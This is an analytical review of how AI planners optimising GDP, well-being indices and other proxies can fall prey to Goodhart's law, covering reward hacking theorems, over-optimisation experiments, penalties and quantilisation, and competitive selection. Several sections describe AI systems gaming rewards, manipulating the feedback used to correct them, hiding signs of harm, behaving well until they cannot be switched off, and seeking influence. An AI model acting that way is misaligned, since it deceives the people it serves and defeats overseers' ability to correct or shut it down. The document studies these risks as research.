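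In the other proposal, *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to offer an optional chatbot mode trained for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. They cite research in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it.

Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a comforting answer each time, but after several weeks it may have kept the user from facing the truth. Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals that could catch this, at increasing cost:

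- **Scores for single replies.** These would reward habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping a user tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would still have to check that the habits lead to better outcomes.
- **Predicted outcomes.** A second model would estimate from part of a conversation how things will turn out, which gives the assistant feedback before the real outcome is known.
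- **Whole conversations.** Training would favour conversations that users regret less, or that leave them with more clarity, when researchers ask them days or weeks later.

Anderson and colleagues have not trained such an assistant. They accept that follow-ups would be sparse and noisy, that collecting them could threaten privacy, and that an assistant that pushes back may become paternalistic. Their main answer is that users would opt in, choose how much the assistant challenges them and overrule it when they like. A government could not offer the same protection, because people cannot opt out of a tax schedule.

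### Weights, happiness scales and Goodhart's law

Any index that combines several measures contains value judgements, and more data can't remove them. Statisticians can estimate how many people are lonely or poor, but not how much weight loneliness should get relative to poverty. Ruan and colleagues accept this and want public deliberation to set the weights.

Even the choice of indicators can be contentious. Ruan and colleagues list divorce rates among the useful signs of relational well-being. A system trained to lower the divorce rate could do so by making divorce harder to get, which would trap people in bad marriages.

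Life satisfaction surveys let each person weigh what matters in their own life, but people use the scale differently. Two people with similarly good lives might answer 6 and 8 out of 10. Researchers can partly correct for this by asking everyone to rate the same fictional person's life, or by following the same people over time. An AI system rewarded for raising the raw average would still favour people whose answers change easily, who may not be the people it helps most.

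Averages are unreliable even when everyone uses the scale the same way, because the steps on it may differ in size. Suppose a survey offers three answers, scored 1, 2 and 3. Everyone in one town answers 2. In a second town, half the people answer 1 and half answer 3, so both towns average 2. Which town is happier depends on the level of happiness behind each answer, which the scores don't show. If the levels are 0, 1 and 5, the second town is happier, with an average of 2.5 against 1. If they are 0, 4 and 5, the first town is happier, with 4 against 2.5.

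The economists Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball want governments to collect such surveys, but don't think the surveys are ready to compete with traditional economic indicators. One reason is that people don't always choose what they expect to make them most satisfied. In an earlier study of hypothetical choices, people were more likely to pick a higher-income option than to say it would make them happier or more satisfied. A single happiness question may therefore give income and consumption too little weight, although GDP probably gives them too much.

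In Supply Side Liberal's *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, Kimball explains why underweighting some parts of welfare in a life satisfaction survey matters more once the survey becomes a target. A government with a limited budget would fund whatever raises measured life satisfaction most. If people's answers give too little weight to the future, to foreigners or to consumption, it would spend too little on education, foreign aid or income support. Measured life satisfaction would then rise while the things it underweights got worse, making it a poorer guide to welfare than before. To be sure an index can't backfire, its designers would have to show that it can never rise while overall well-being falls.

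No existing index comes close to that standard. Benjamin and colleagues see promise in combining many survey questions into a more comprehensive index, though they say this approach also has unsolved problems. A better index should take longer to diverge from welfare when it is optimised, but it could still diverge, so the case for indicators also depends on limiting the optimisation.

### Targets instead of maximums

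Many central banks aim for inflation of about 2 percent, not for the lowest inflation they can get. Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EconGym*, built this idea into a simulator in which AI systems can play governments, central banks, firms and households. The tax authority's reward can simply be growth:

reward = (this year's GDP / last year's GDP) − 1

The central bank's reward has targets:

reward = exp(−[(π − π*)² + λ(g − g*)²])

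Here π is inflation, g is growth, and π* and g* are their targets, typically 2 and 5 percent. λ sets how much growth matters compared with inflation. The reward is 1 when both are on target and falls towards zero as either rises above or drops below its target. The table below assumes that inflation is on target, λ is 0.1 and the rates are in percentage points.

| Growth | Reward for maximising growth | Reward with a 5 percent target |
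|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 3% | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 7% | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 9% | 0.09 | 0.20 |

A system rewarded for every increase in growth has a reason to try more and more extreme policies. If it is instead rewarded for keeping growth close to 5 percent, it has no reason to go higher. The drawback is that 7 percent growth from a useful invention then scores no better than a sluggish 3 percent.

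Mi, Yang and colleagues define inflation and growth as fractions, so 2 percent is 0.02. The squared gaps are then tiny, and inflation of 12 percent would lower the central bank's reward only from 1 to 0.99. Unless the software rescales the numbers, the central bank would have little incentive to reduce them. The paper also defines GDP in the growth reward as nominal, or unadjusted for inflation, so a tax authority could get a higher reward simply because prices rose.

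A target also doesn't restrict how the system reaches it. A central bank that held inflation at 2 percent by causing a recession would lose some reward for low growth, but none for the people who lost their homes. The system also still maximises its reward, so if it scores 0.98, it may go to great lengths for the last 0.02 unless its designers tell it when to stop.

In EconGym's experiments, the simulated economy lasted 5 years when reinforcement learning controlled taxes, pensions and the central bank together, and 73 years with just a central bank following a standard interest-rate rule. These results suggest that a target for one authority can't make up for problems elsewhere, though the experiments don't compare the two kinds of reward directly.

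### Several measures with floors

Manheim recommends using several measures because whatever a single measure leaves out effectively counts for nothing. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's rating, then science, art and sport have a weight of zero. Adding even a rough measure of art teaching gives the school a reason to keep teaching art. Extra measures are less useful if the same trick works on all of them, as when pupils cheat in every exam.

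Researchers could combine the measures by multiplying them, so that a score of zero in one makes the total zero. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, tested such an index:

score = agency × well-being × economic stability

Agency depends on employment, wages and what happens to the hours that automation frees. Well-being depends on time for family and rest, and stability depends on income per head, inequality and employment. Kandasamy trained agents to play industry, government and the population, with this score as the reward. In a scenario modelled on the United States, the trained agents automated about 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour working week. Well-being at least doubled because people had more free time, but agency fell from about 0.95 to about 0.7. The total score still rose to between 1.4 and 1.7, compared with 1.05 to 1.15 for agents that followed Kandasamy's formula for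 the best level of automation.

Multiplying the parts of the score therefore gives less protection than it seems to. It stops a system from letting one part fall to zero, but a large gain in free time can still outweigh a serious loss of agency. With agency at 0.7, free time at 2.2 and the third part at 1, the score is about 1.5. Kandasamy says agency fell because wages dropped below a living wage, and concludes that governments should enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score.

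The explanation about wages is doubtful because agency in Kandasamy's model also falls when freed hours go to neither family nor rest. With 35 hours automated, 95 percent employment and the highest redistribution the simulation allows, agency would be about 0.68 even if wages stayed above the floor. The experiment is better evidence that a composite score can hide losses than that this floor would prevent them.

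A floor can enter training as a penalty:

reward = growth − k × shortfall

Suppose a system's score is growth minus k times the shortfall, which is how far a protected measure, such as the income of the poorest tenth, has dropped below its minimum. If k is 2, a policy with 5 percent growth and a shortfall of 1 point scores 3, while a harmless policy with 2.5 percent growth scores 2.5. The system would choose the harmful policy, so designers would have to set k much higher or rule out such policies altogether.

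Floors can also become targets. Manheim cites limits on how long airline crews may work. Airlines began scheduling crews as close to the limits as possible, and some crews may now work longer than they did before the limits existed. In the same way, a planner with a floor on the incomes of the poor has no reason to raise those incomes above it.

### Held-out, secret and changing measures

A held-out indicator is one that is not used in training or in choosing between systems. AI developers already keep some test questions out of the training data to see whether a model has learned something general. A government could likewise train a planner on GDP and unemployment, then check working hours, debt and mental health to see whether the gains were real.

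Such a check could catch policies that raise GDP but lower welfare, as some did in EconGym. In one run, a fixed formula set taxes, reinforcement learning ran the pension system and a language model controlled the central bank. GDP was 32 percent higher than in the run with only a rule-following central bank, and inequality was lower. But people worked 29 percent more, and welfare was 7 percent lower. Mi, Yang and colleagues say that hybrids like this one produce the highest welfare, but the results they summarise contradict this for this run. In their pension experiments, a later retirement age also raised GDP and lowered welfare.

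In a real economy, the held-out figures would themselves be proxies. Each held-out indicator can also support only a few decisions before a government needs a new one. If the government tests twenty planners and keeps the one with the best mental health figures, for example, those figures are no longer held out.

Manheim suggests that managers can make measures harder to game by keeping them secret, choosing the weights after everyone has acted, or picking the weights at random. But people gradually work out a secret measure from who gets rewarded, and choosing weights afterwards delays feedback and invites favouritism. People may also see random rewards as unfair. Manheim's paper is conceptual and doesn't test how well these methods work.

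These safeguards against gaming would need changes to work on an AI system. A measure can't stay secret if it is part of the reward, because training adjusts the system towards behaviour that scored higher. Random weights don't help much either. Suppose ten indicators each have a one-in-ten chance of counting in a given year. A system that maximises its average reward will behave as if each indicator had a fixed weight of one tenth. Replacing the indicators from time to time is more promising, since the system can't learn to game a measure it hasn't been trained on.

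A government that hid its AI planner's goals would also lose the openness that Zhang and colleagues value in such planners, and voters could not judge the planner.

### Staying close to ordinary policy

All these methods change what a system is trying to achieve. Designers can also limit how far its behaviour departs from a policy that people already trust, such as what experienced officials would do. One way is a penalty on the difference:

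objective = average reward − β × D

D measures how much the system's choices differ from the trusted policy's. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the system takes an action and p₀ is the probability that the trusted policy takes it. The best system under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to p₀ × exp(reward/β).

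In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different method, quantilisation. The designers rank the trusted policy's actions by expected reward and keep the top fraction q, measured by how often the trusted policy would take each action. The system then picks at random from that fraction. If the trusted policy imitates an official and q is 10 percent, the system makes the kind of choice that falls in the top 10 percent of the official's choices by expected reward.

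Suppose a town's officials respond to unemployment in three ways. They hold job fairs 60 percent of the time, which earns a reward of 1, and subsidise hiring 39 percent of the time, which earns a reward of 2. The other 1 percent of the time, they reclassify jobseekers by sending them on courses, which helps nobody but earns a reward of 5. The table shows how often different systems would choose each action.

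| System | Job fairs | Hiring subsidies | Reclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted officials | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Penalty, β = 2 | 46% | 49% | 6% |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 27% | 48% | 25% |
| Penalty, β = 0.5 | 2% | 9% | 90% |
| Quantiliser, q = 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Maximiser | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the penalty, how often the system chooses reclassification depends on the size of the false reward. If reclassification earned 10 instead of 5, even the system with β at 2 would choose it about 42 percent of the time. The quantiliser would still choose it 10 percent of the time, because it uses the reward only to rank actions.

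A quantiliser can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, so the expected harm from a single decision is at most 1/q times what it would be under that policy, whatever form the harm takes. If q is 10 percent, the expected harm is at most ten times what officials would have caused.

A tenfold increase in risk may still be too much. If the town makes this decision every month, the chance of reclassifying people at least once in a year is 11 percent for the officials and 72 percent for the quantiliser. The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted policy is. Governments have falsified statistics and printed enough money to cause hyperinflation, so a system that imitates typical governments might do the same.

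Penalties have more practical evidence behind them than quantilisation, though they are not a cure. Developers routinely use them when training chatbots on human ratings, to stop the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2023) compared a proxy reward with a more reliable one that stood in for human judgement. For a given distance from the original model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the reliable one. Its effect was much like that of stopping the training early. The main support for quantilisation is Taylor's proof, and there is no known test of the method on real economic policy.

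Both methods give up some of the discovery that Silver and Sutton hope for. A quantiliser can't choose an action that the trusted policy would never take, and a strong penalty makes unusual actions rare, whether they are harmful tricks or real improvements. A government could relax the limits as it gained confidence in the planner, but it would have to base that confidence on indicators that the planner had not learned to exploit.

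## The case that any indicator fails under strong optimisation

Targets, floors and penalties limit how far an AI system can push an indicator. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, think these limits only delay the indicator's failure. Every indicator differs from welfare in some cases. A weak search for high scores mostly finds good policies, but as the search gets stronger, it finds more policies that score well only because the indicator differs from welfare.

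Several mathematical results support this argument, though each depends on assumptions about the indicator's errors or omissions. Under other assumptions, strong optimisation does no harm.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. Its examples are mostly about school tests and wind speeds, but each of the four has an economic counterpart.

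Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, as when the town kept the luckiest of its ten job programmes. Suppose a government copies the tax system of whichever country reported the fastest growth last year. That country probably has better policies than most, but it probably also had a good harvest, or its figure was an early estimate that statisticians will later revise down. The copied tax system will therefore usually disappoint, and the same problem arises with any inexact measure.

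Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes an indicator outside the range where people observed its relation to the goal. Cutting inflation from 10 percent to 2 percent usually helps households. A planner that extrapolated from this might aim for −5 percent, where falling prices make debts harder to repay and lead firms to lay people off.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes an indicator in a way that doesn't affect the goal. GDP and living standards tend to rise together because higher productivity raises both. A planner that raises GDP by lengthening the working week doesn't raise productivity, so it has no reason to expect the usual improvement in living standards.

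Adversarial Goodhart involves other people or systems with their own goals. If a government pays firms for every new hire, some firms will dismiss workers and rehire them, so hiring rises while employment stays the same. Economists call this a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The categories overlap, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" covers too much and that the regressional form isn't what Goodhart's law was about. The distinctions are still useful for choosing a remedy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest to deal with, because standard statistics can correct for noise. It considers the extremal form harder to anticipate, because the change in behaviour is sudden.

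### When more selection still helps

The noisy case has an exact solution. Write the indicator as

I = W + e

where W is welfare and e is the error, meaning everything that changes the indicator without changing welfare. Suppose both vary from policy to policy around an average of zero, both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the error is independent of welfare. Their variances, σW² and σe², measure how widely they spread.

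To predict W from I, find the fraction b that makes the remainder, W − bI, unrelated to I. The covariance between them is

Cov(W − bI, I) = σW² − b(σW² + σe²)

This is zero when b = σW²/(σW² + σe²). For normal distributions, zero covariance implies independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. Expected welfare for a given score is therefore

E[W | I] = I × σW² / (σW² + σe²)

If welfare and error each have a variance of 1, expected welfare is half the score. The table shows the results when a government generates policies at random and keeps the highest-scoring one.

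| Policies tried | Winner's average score | Winner's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The winner's score overstates its welfare by a growing amount, but welfare keeps rising. In this case, a government should discount the score and keep searching.

Real errors are often related to welfare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal case to allow for this. If c is the covariance between welfare and error, the formula becomes

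E[W | I] = I × (σW² + c) / (σW² + σe² + 2c)

As long as welfare varies more than the error does, the expected welfare of the highest-scoring policies still rises without limit, even though the score becomes less and less useful for picking the best among them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart.

Even with normal distributions, the result can reverse if the error varies more than welfare. With σW² = 1, σe² = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so each extra point on the indicator comes with a quarter of a point less welfare. This could happen if the policies that raise GDP most do so mainly by making people work exhausting hours.

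### When the highest scores are mostly error

Extreme values are very rare under a normal distribution and much more common under heavy-tailed distributions, which often describe quantities such as personal wealth. If an indicator's errors are heavy-tailed and welfare is not, an enormous score is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from an exceptionally good policy.

The next table compares two kinds of error. Both have three times the variance of welfare. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with fatter ends.

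| Indicator score | Expected welfare, normal errors | Expected welfare, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

The indicator with heavy-tailed errors is the better guide at a score of 3, because most of its errors are small, but at a score of 20 it is almost uninformative. A government that tested both indicators on ordinary policies could easily prefer the one that fails at high scores.

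Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that welfare and error are independent, that welfare has a finite average, and that the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than welfare's. If a system keeps only policies that score above a threshold, and the threshold keeps rising, the expected welfare of those policies eventually falls back to the average for policies chosen at random. A penalty for departing from a trusted policy doesn't reliably prevent this, because a system can get a huge average reward from actions it takes very rarely.

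Kwa and colleagues also prove a more optimistic result. If welfare has no upper limit, and the error is independent and has a light enough tail, as with a normal distribution, expected welfare rises without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form, in which large errors tend to occur where welfare is low. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts expected welfare to a quarter, and expected welfare approaches its minimum as the threshold keeps rising. Welfare falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so the way errors relate to welfare can matter as much as how extreme they get.

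There is little evidence about which case is typical. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models, trained to predict human ratings of chatbot answers, gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But they warn that heavy tails are common in real-world data, and that error and welfare probably aren't independent in practice.

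### When the indicator omits something

An indicator can fail even when it is measured without error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) assume perfect measurement and ask what happens when an objective leaves out some of what people value.

Their model describes the world as a list of attributes, such as income, health and leisure. People are better off with more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The AI's objective rises with some attributes and doesn't depend on the others. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and the AI keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as possible.

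If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise the AI could still raise its score, for example by exchanging some of the remaining leisure for income.

Suppose people value income, health, leisure and clean air equally, and utility is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A society that starts with 4 of each has a total of 16 and some unused resources. An AI rewarded only for income could first use the spare resources to raise income to 7.2, which brings the total to 19.2. It would then sacrifice the other three to raise income further, until income reached 10 and the others reached zero. The table shows where it would finish with broader objectives.

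| Attributes in the objective | Final utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 |

With three attributes, the society ends up better off than it started, even though an omitted attribute, such as clean air, has fallen to zero. Leaving something out is therefore not always disastrous.

Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires utility and resource use to change continuously and rise with every attribute. It also requires that, for any level of utility, the states at least that good and within the resource limit form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can keep rising or falling forever without exhausting the resources or pushing utility below that level.

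Neth points out that the theorem doesn't show a loss if the lowest possible level isn't very low, and that its assumptions exclude any utility function with a worst possible value. Neth's alternative condition is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it reaches its minimum is worse than today. If this holds, an AI that fully maximises the objective must leave people worse off. In the example, a society that started with 4.5 of every attribute would meet this condition, because its total is 18 and no feasible state with an attribute at zero has a total above 17.3.

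This seems plausible for a reasonably healthy society and an indicator like GDP. A country with no leisure or clean air would probably be worse than most countries today, however rich it was. But the result covers only the end of the process, not how soon the losses begin.

### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

An ideal indicator would never reward a change for the worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how demanding that requirement is. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the opposite order to the true reward:

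J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. J₁ is a policy's expected reward under the proxy, and J₂ is its expected true reward. The proxy is unhackable if there is no pair of policies where switching from one to the other raises J₁ but lowers J₂.

Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends on what the system does in each state. It also assumes that the system can vary the probability of each action freely, at least within some small range. Under these conditions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

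Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cleaning robot. The attic, the bedroom and the kitchen matter equally to its owner, but the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this reward never prefers a worse plan to a better one. Now let the robot vary how often it cleans:

| Plan | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Attic every day | 1.0 | 1.0 |
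| Attic nine days in ten, kitchen every day | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The worse plan now earns the higher reward. This happens because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. When two such sums have different weights, some small change to the policy will raise one and lower the other, unless one sum is a rescaled copy of the other.

A government could avoid the theorem by letting its planner choose only from a short list of policies. For a finite list, a useful unhackable proxy always exists under a mild condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original paper's version of this condition. But someone would have to find the proxy, which may require knowing the true ranking.

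The theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee against hacking, and doesn't show that most indicators do serious harm. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks just two nearly identical policies, even if no training process would go from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive".

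### Experiments on over-optimisation

The best-known experiments are those of Gao and colleagues (2022), who optimised a chatbot against the proxy and tracked a "gold" score that stood in for human judgement. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the chatbot's divergence from its original behaviour, then fell as the proxy score kept rising. The researchers cautioned that their chatbots were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the same curves might not hold for more capable systems.

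In other early experiments, cited by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

Newer work largely confirms that proxies wear out, and helps explain when. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a large gold model. They then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. In their theoretical model, where the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the gain can't exceed

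σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in true quality, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation can't be relied on to help and may do harm.

The best gains in the experiments closely followed the predicted pattern. The maximum gain grows very slowly with more data. In the theory, using 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, raises it by only about 40 percent.

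True quality doesn't always rise and then fall, though. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes this pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality could also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An imperfect proxy can be harmless if, for example, it overstates every answer's quality by the same amount, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

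In these experiments, one AI model judged text in place of people. The results show that a learned proxy can fail after a promising start, but they can't show how soon GDP or unemployment would fail.

### Feedback that a system can manipulate

Silver and Sutton say people can correct a bad reward. Steven Byrnes agrees with them that systems trained mainly on experience could become extremely capable, but doesn't think user feedback would keep these systems safe.

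In their scheme, feedback only changes the weights on the measured signals. Byrnes argues that choosing a better combination of those signals doesn't help if every combination would reward something dangerous when optimised hard enough. For example, a system rewarded for its user's fitness might force the user to exercise. If a penalty for signs of distress were added, the system could avoid the penalty by hiding the signs.

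The system can also influence the feedback. Suppose a planner learns from GDP, and household complaints shift the weights when growth does too much harm. The planner could reduce complaints by improving people's lives. It could also send out payments just before each survey, make complaining difficult, or persuade people that something else caused their hardship. In each case households would appear satisfied, so the weights would not change.

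Byrnes expects that for quite a while developers will be able to correct bad behaviour by noticing it, changing the reward and training again. This method fails once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. Years of successful corrections would then be poor evidence that the next one will work.

The argument applies to systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks today's chatbots are different because they learn mostly by imitating human writing, and so pick up human habits of kindness and cooperation. The case against Silver and Sutton's plan rests on reasoning about how reinforcement learning algorithms work, not on an experiment with a planner. Byrnes believes a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody has found one.

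### Do trained systems maximise their reward?

The theorems mostly describe a system that reaches the highest possible score, or a search that keeps only the highest scorers. Real training may not fit either description. In reinforcement learning, the reward strengthens behaviour that has already happened, and it need not become the system's goal. A planner trained on GDP might acquire habits that raised GDP during training, such as funding roads and cutting tariffs. If it never tried falsifying the accounts during training, the reward would not have strengthened that behaviour.

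Byrnes accepts that reward and goal can differ, as they do for the many people who avoid an addictive drug because they know they would come to crave it. This difference is another source of risk for developers, because they can no longer tell from the reward what the system is trying to do. A system that keeps learning after release may also find a trick by accident, get rewarded for it and repeat it.

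Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training almost never produces a system that fully achieves its objective. The model may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are limited, and the search stops before it is complete. They conclude that there should be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance at what point optimisation will become harmful.

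Their premise doesn't establish that serious harm is likely, because an unknown error might be heavy-tailed but might equally be benign. However, a system can exploit a flaw without being a perfect maximiser. Skalse and colleagues note that in some known cases of reward hacking, the system scored well below the highest possible score.

Optimising some imperfect proxies still improves on the present. Neth compares the result with both the best achievable outcome and the present. In the example with three of four attributes, the society ends up 2.7 points short of the best outcome but 1.3 points better off than before. If measuring the fourth attribute would lose the society more than 2.7 points, the incomplete objective is the better choice. Capping the reward can also help, because it removes the extreme scores that make heavy-tailed errors so damaging.

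Neth also suggests stopping whenever people notice that life is getting worse, then building a better proxy and starting again. This requires only a rough sense of whether welfare is rising or falling. But people must notice in time, and the system must let them switch it off, which Byrnes doubts.

### What would settle the dispute

Simulated economies offer the most direct test, because a computer can calculate the welfare of every simulated household. Researchers could train planners on GDP or a broader index, increase the optimisation in steps and record welfare at each step. If welfare levelled off across many different economies, that would support using better indicators and moderate limits on optimisation. If it usually collapsed, even with broad indices, the pessimists would have a much stronger case.

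Real data could show how an indicator's errors relate to independent evidence on living standards. The data are less likely to show how heavy the tails are, because governments have tried few policies as extreme as those a powerful AI might find.

Maier and colleagues' argument would weaken if researchers could predict the turning point in a new setting before reaching it. Aouad and colleagues' formula is a step toward such predictions, but they have tested it only on chatbot answers.

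Testing Byrnes's argument would require capable agents that can influence the feedback used to correct them. Researchers could see whether the agents learn to influence it, and whether correcting them removes the behaviour or just teaches them to hide it. A reassuring result would hold only for agents no more capable than those tested, since Byrnes predicts that correction will work until systems are capable enough to plan around it.

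## The case that competition selects for the indicator anyway

The arguments so far are about what people choose to reward an AI system for. Some researchers think competition will spread the AI systems that raise GDP, profit or approval ratings, even if nobody trains an AI on those numbers.

### Getting what you can measure

In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that trial and error works only when results can be measured quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because it can't quickly measure whether the help succeeded.

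The same gap exists in public policy, where it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to help people live well. Institutions already lean towards the measurable goals. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for any goal that can be scored. Human deliberation about the future would then have less and less influence over society's direction.

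People might judge a police force by how many complaints it receives and how safe residents say they feel. At first, the easiest way to improve both measures is to police better. As the search for strategies gets stronger, it also finds ways to hide failures, suppress complaints and create a false sense of security.

People would notice some of this and repair the measures. Christiano thinks repairs would work for a while, then fail as the systems became too complicated for unaided human reasoning. Repairing the measures would also take trial and error, which would require another measurable goal. A city might hire an AI auditor to check its crime figures and renew the auditor's contract based on how many errors it reported.

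A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for some time, and appearing prosperous is one of the measurable goals.

Christiano is forecasting what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators want, and he supports the forecast with reasoning rather than data. It depends heavily on AI improving much faster at pursuing measurable goals than at helping people think. If AI advisers were good at explaining what a statistic leaves out, human judgement would not fall behind so quickly.

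### Selection without intent

Natural selection requires variation, an effect of that variation on survival or reproduction, and inheritance. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI meets these conditions, because many developers build systems with different features and competition determines which features become common. Inheritance is simple for software, which anyone with access can copy exactly. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition between corporations and between militaries to favour agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power.

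Suppose 100 towns use AI systems to run their job centres. In 90 towns the system looks for suitable jobs. In the other ten it pushes people into the first vacancy, which lowers the unemployment rate slightly more. Towns review their contracts every year and tend to copy whichever neighbour has the better figures, so that

new ratio of pushy to patient systems = old ratio × 1.2

The pushy system runs about half the job centres after 12 years and 91 percent after 25. Neither system has changed its behaviour or tried to game anything. The pushy system's designers may believe that a quick placement is best for people.

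Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, worked through a similar process in a simulation of 100 laboratories whose scientists never cheat. Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones. Each laboratory has a power W, its chance of detecting a true effect, and an effort e between 1 and 100. Effort slows research down but prevents false alarms:

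false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

The laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 percent. One in ten new hypotheses they test is true. The table applies the model's formulas to a laboratory at the starting effort and to one at the minimum effort.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New studies per 100 periods | 62.5 | 100 |
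| Studies with a publishable result | 12.5% | 68% |
| Publications per 100 periods | 8 | 68 |
| Publications that are false | 36% | 88% |

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, an old laboratory closes in every period. The most successful of ten randomly chosen laboratories then founds a new one, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes. When they held statistical power constant and let effort vary, effort fell and false discoveries multiplied. Replication slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it, even when half of all studies repeated earlier work and the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for a publication.

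Smaldino and McElreath's evidence from real science is consistent with their model. Across 44 reviews of research published between 1960 and 2011, studies had on average a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and that chance did not improve over time despite repeated calls for better methods. Smaldino and McElreath call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

Selection by national statistics would be weaker than selection by publications, because a country's GDP depends on much besides its AI systems, while a laboratory's papers are its own work. Governments would often copy countries that had just been lucky. Profits and user numbers are easier to trace to a particular system, so they are more likely to drive selection in practice.

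Christiano raises the more worrying possibility that a system that wants influence has a reason to score well on any measure, because high scores bring it more influence. Buyers who favour systems that seem cooperative would also favour systems that are good at seeming cooperative. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce a system that seeks influence.

### Who chooses and who pays

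Buyers may keep using a system that does harm, because the harm often falls on somebody else. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and receive no compensation.

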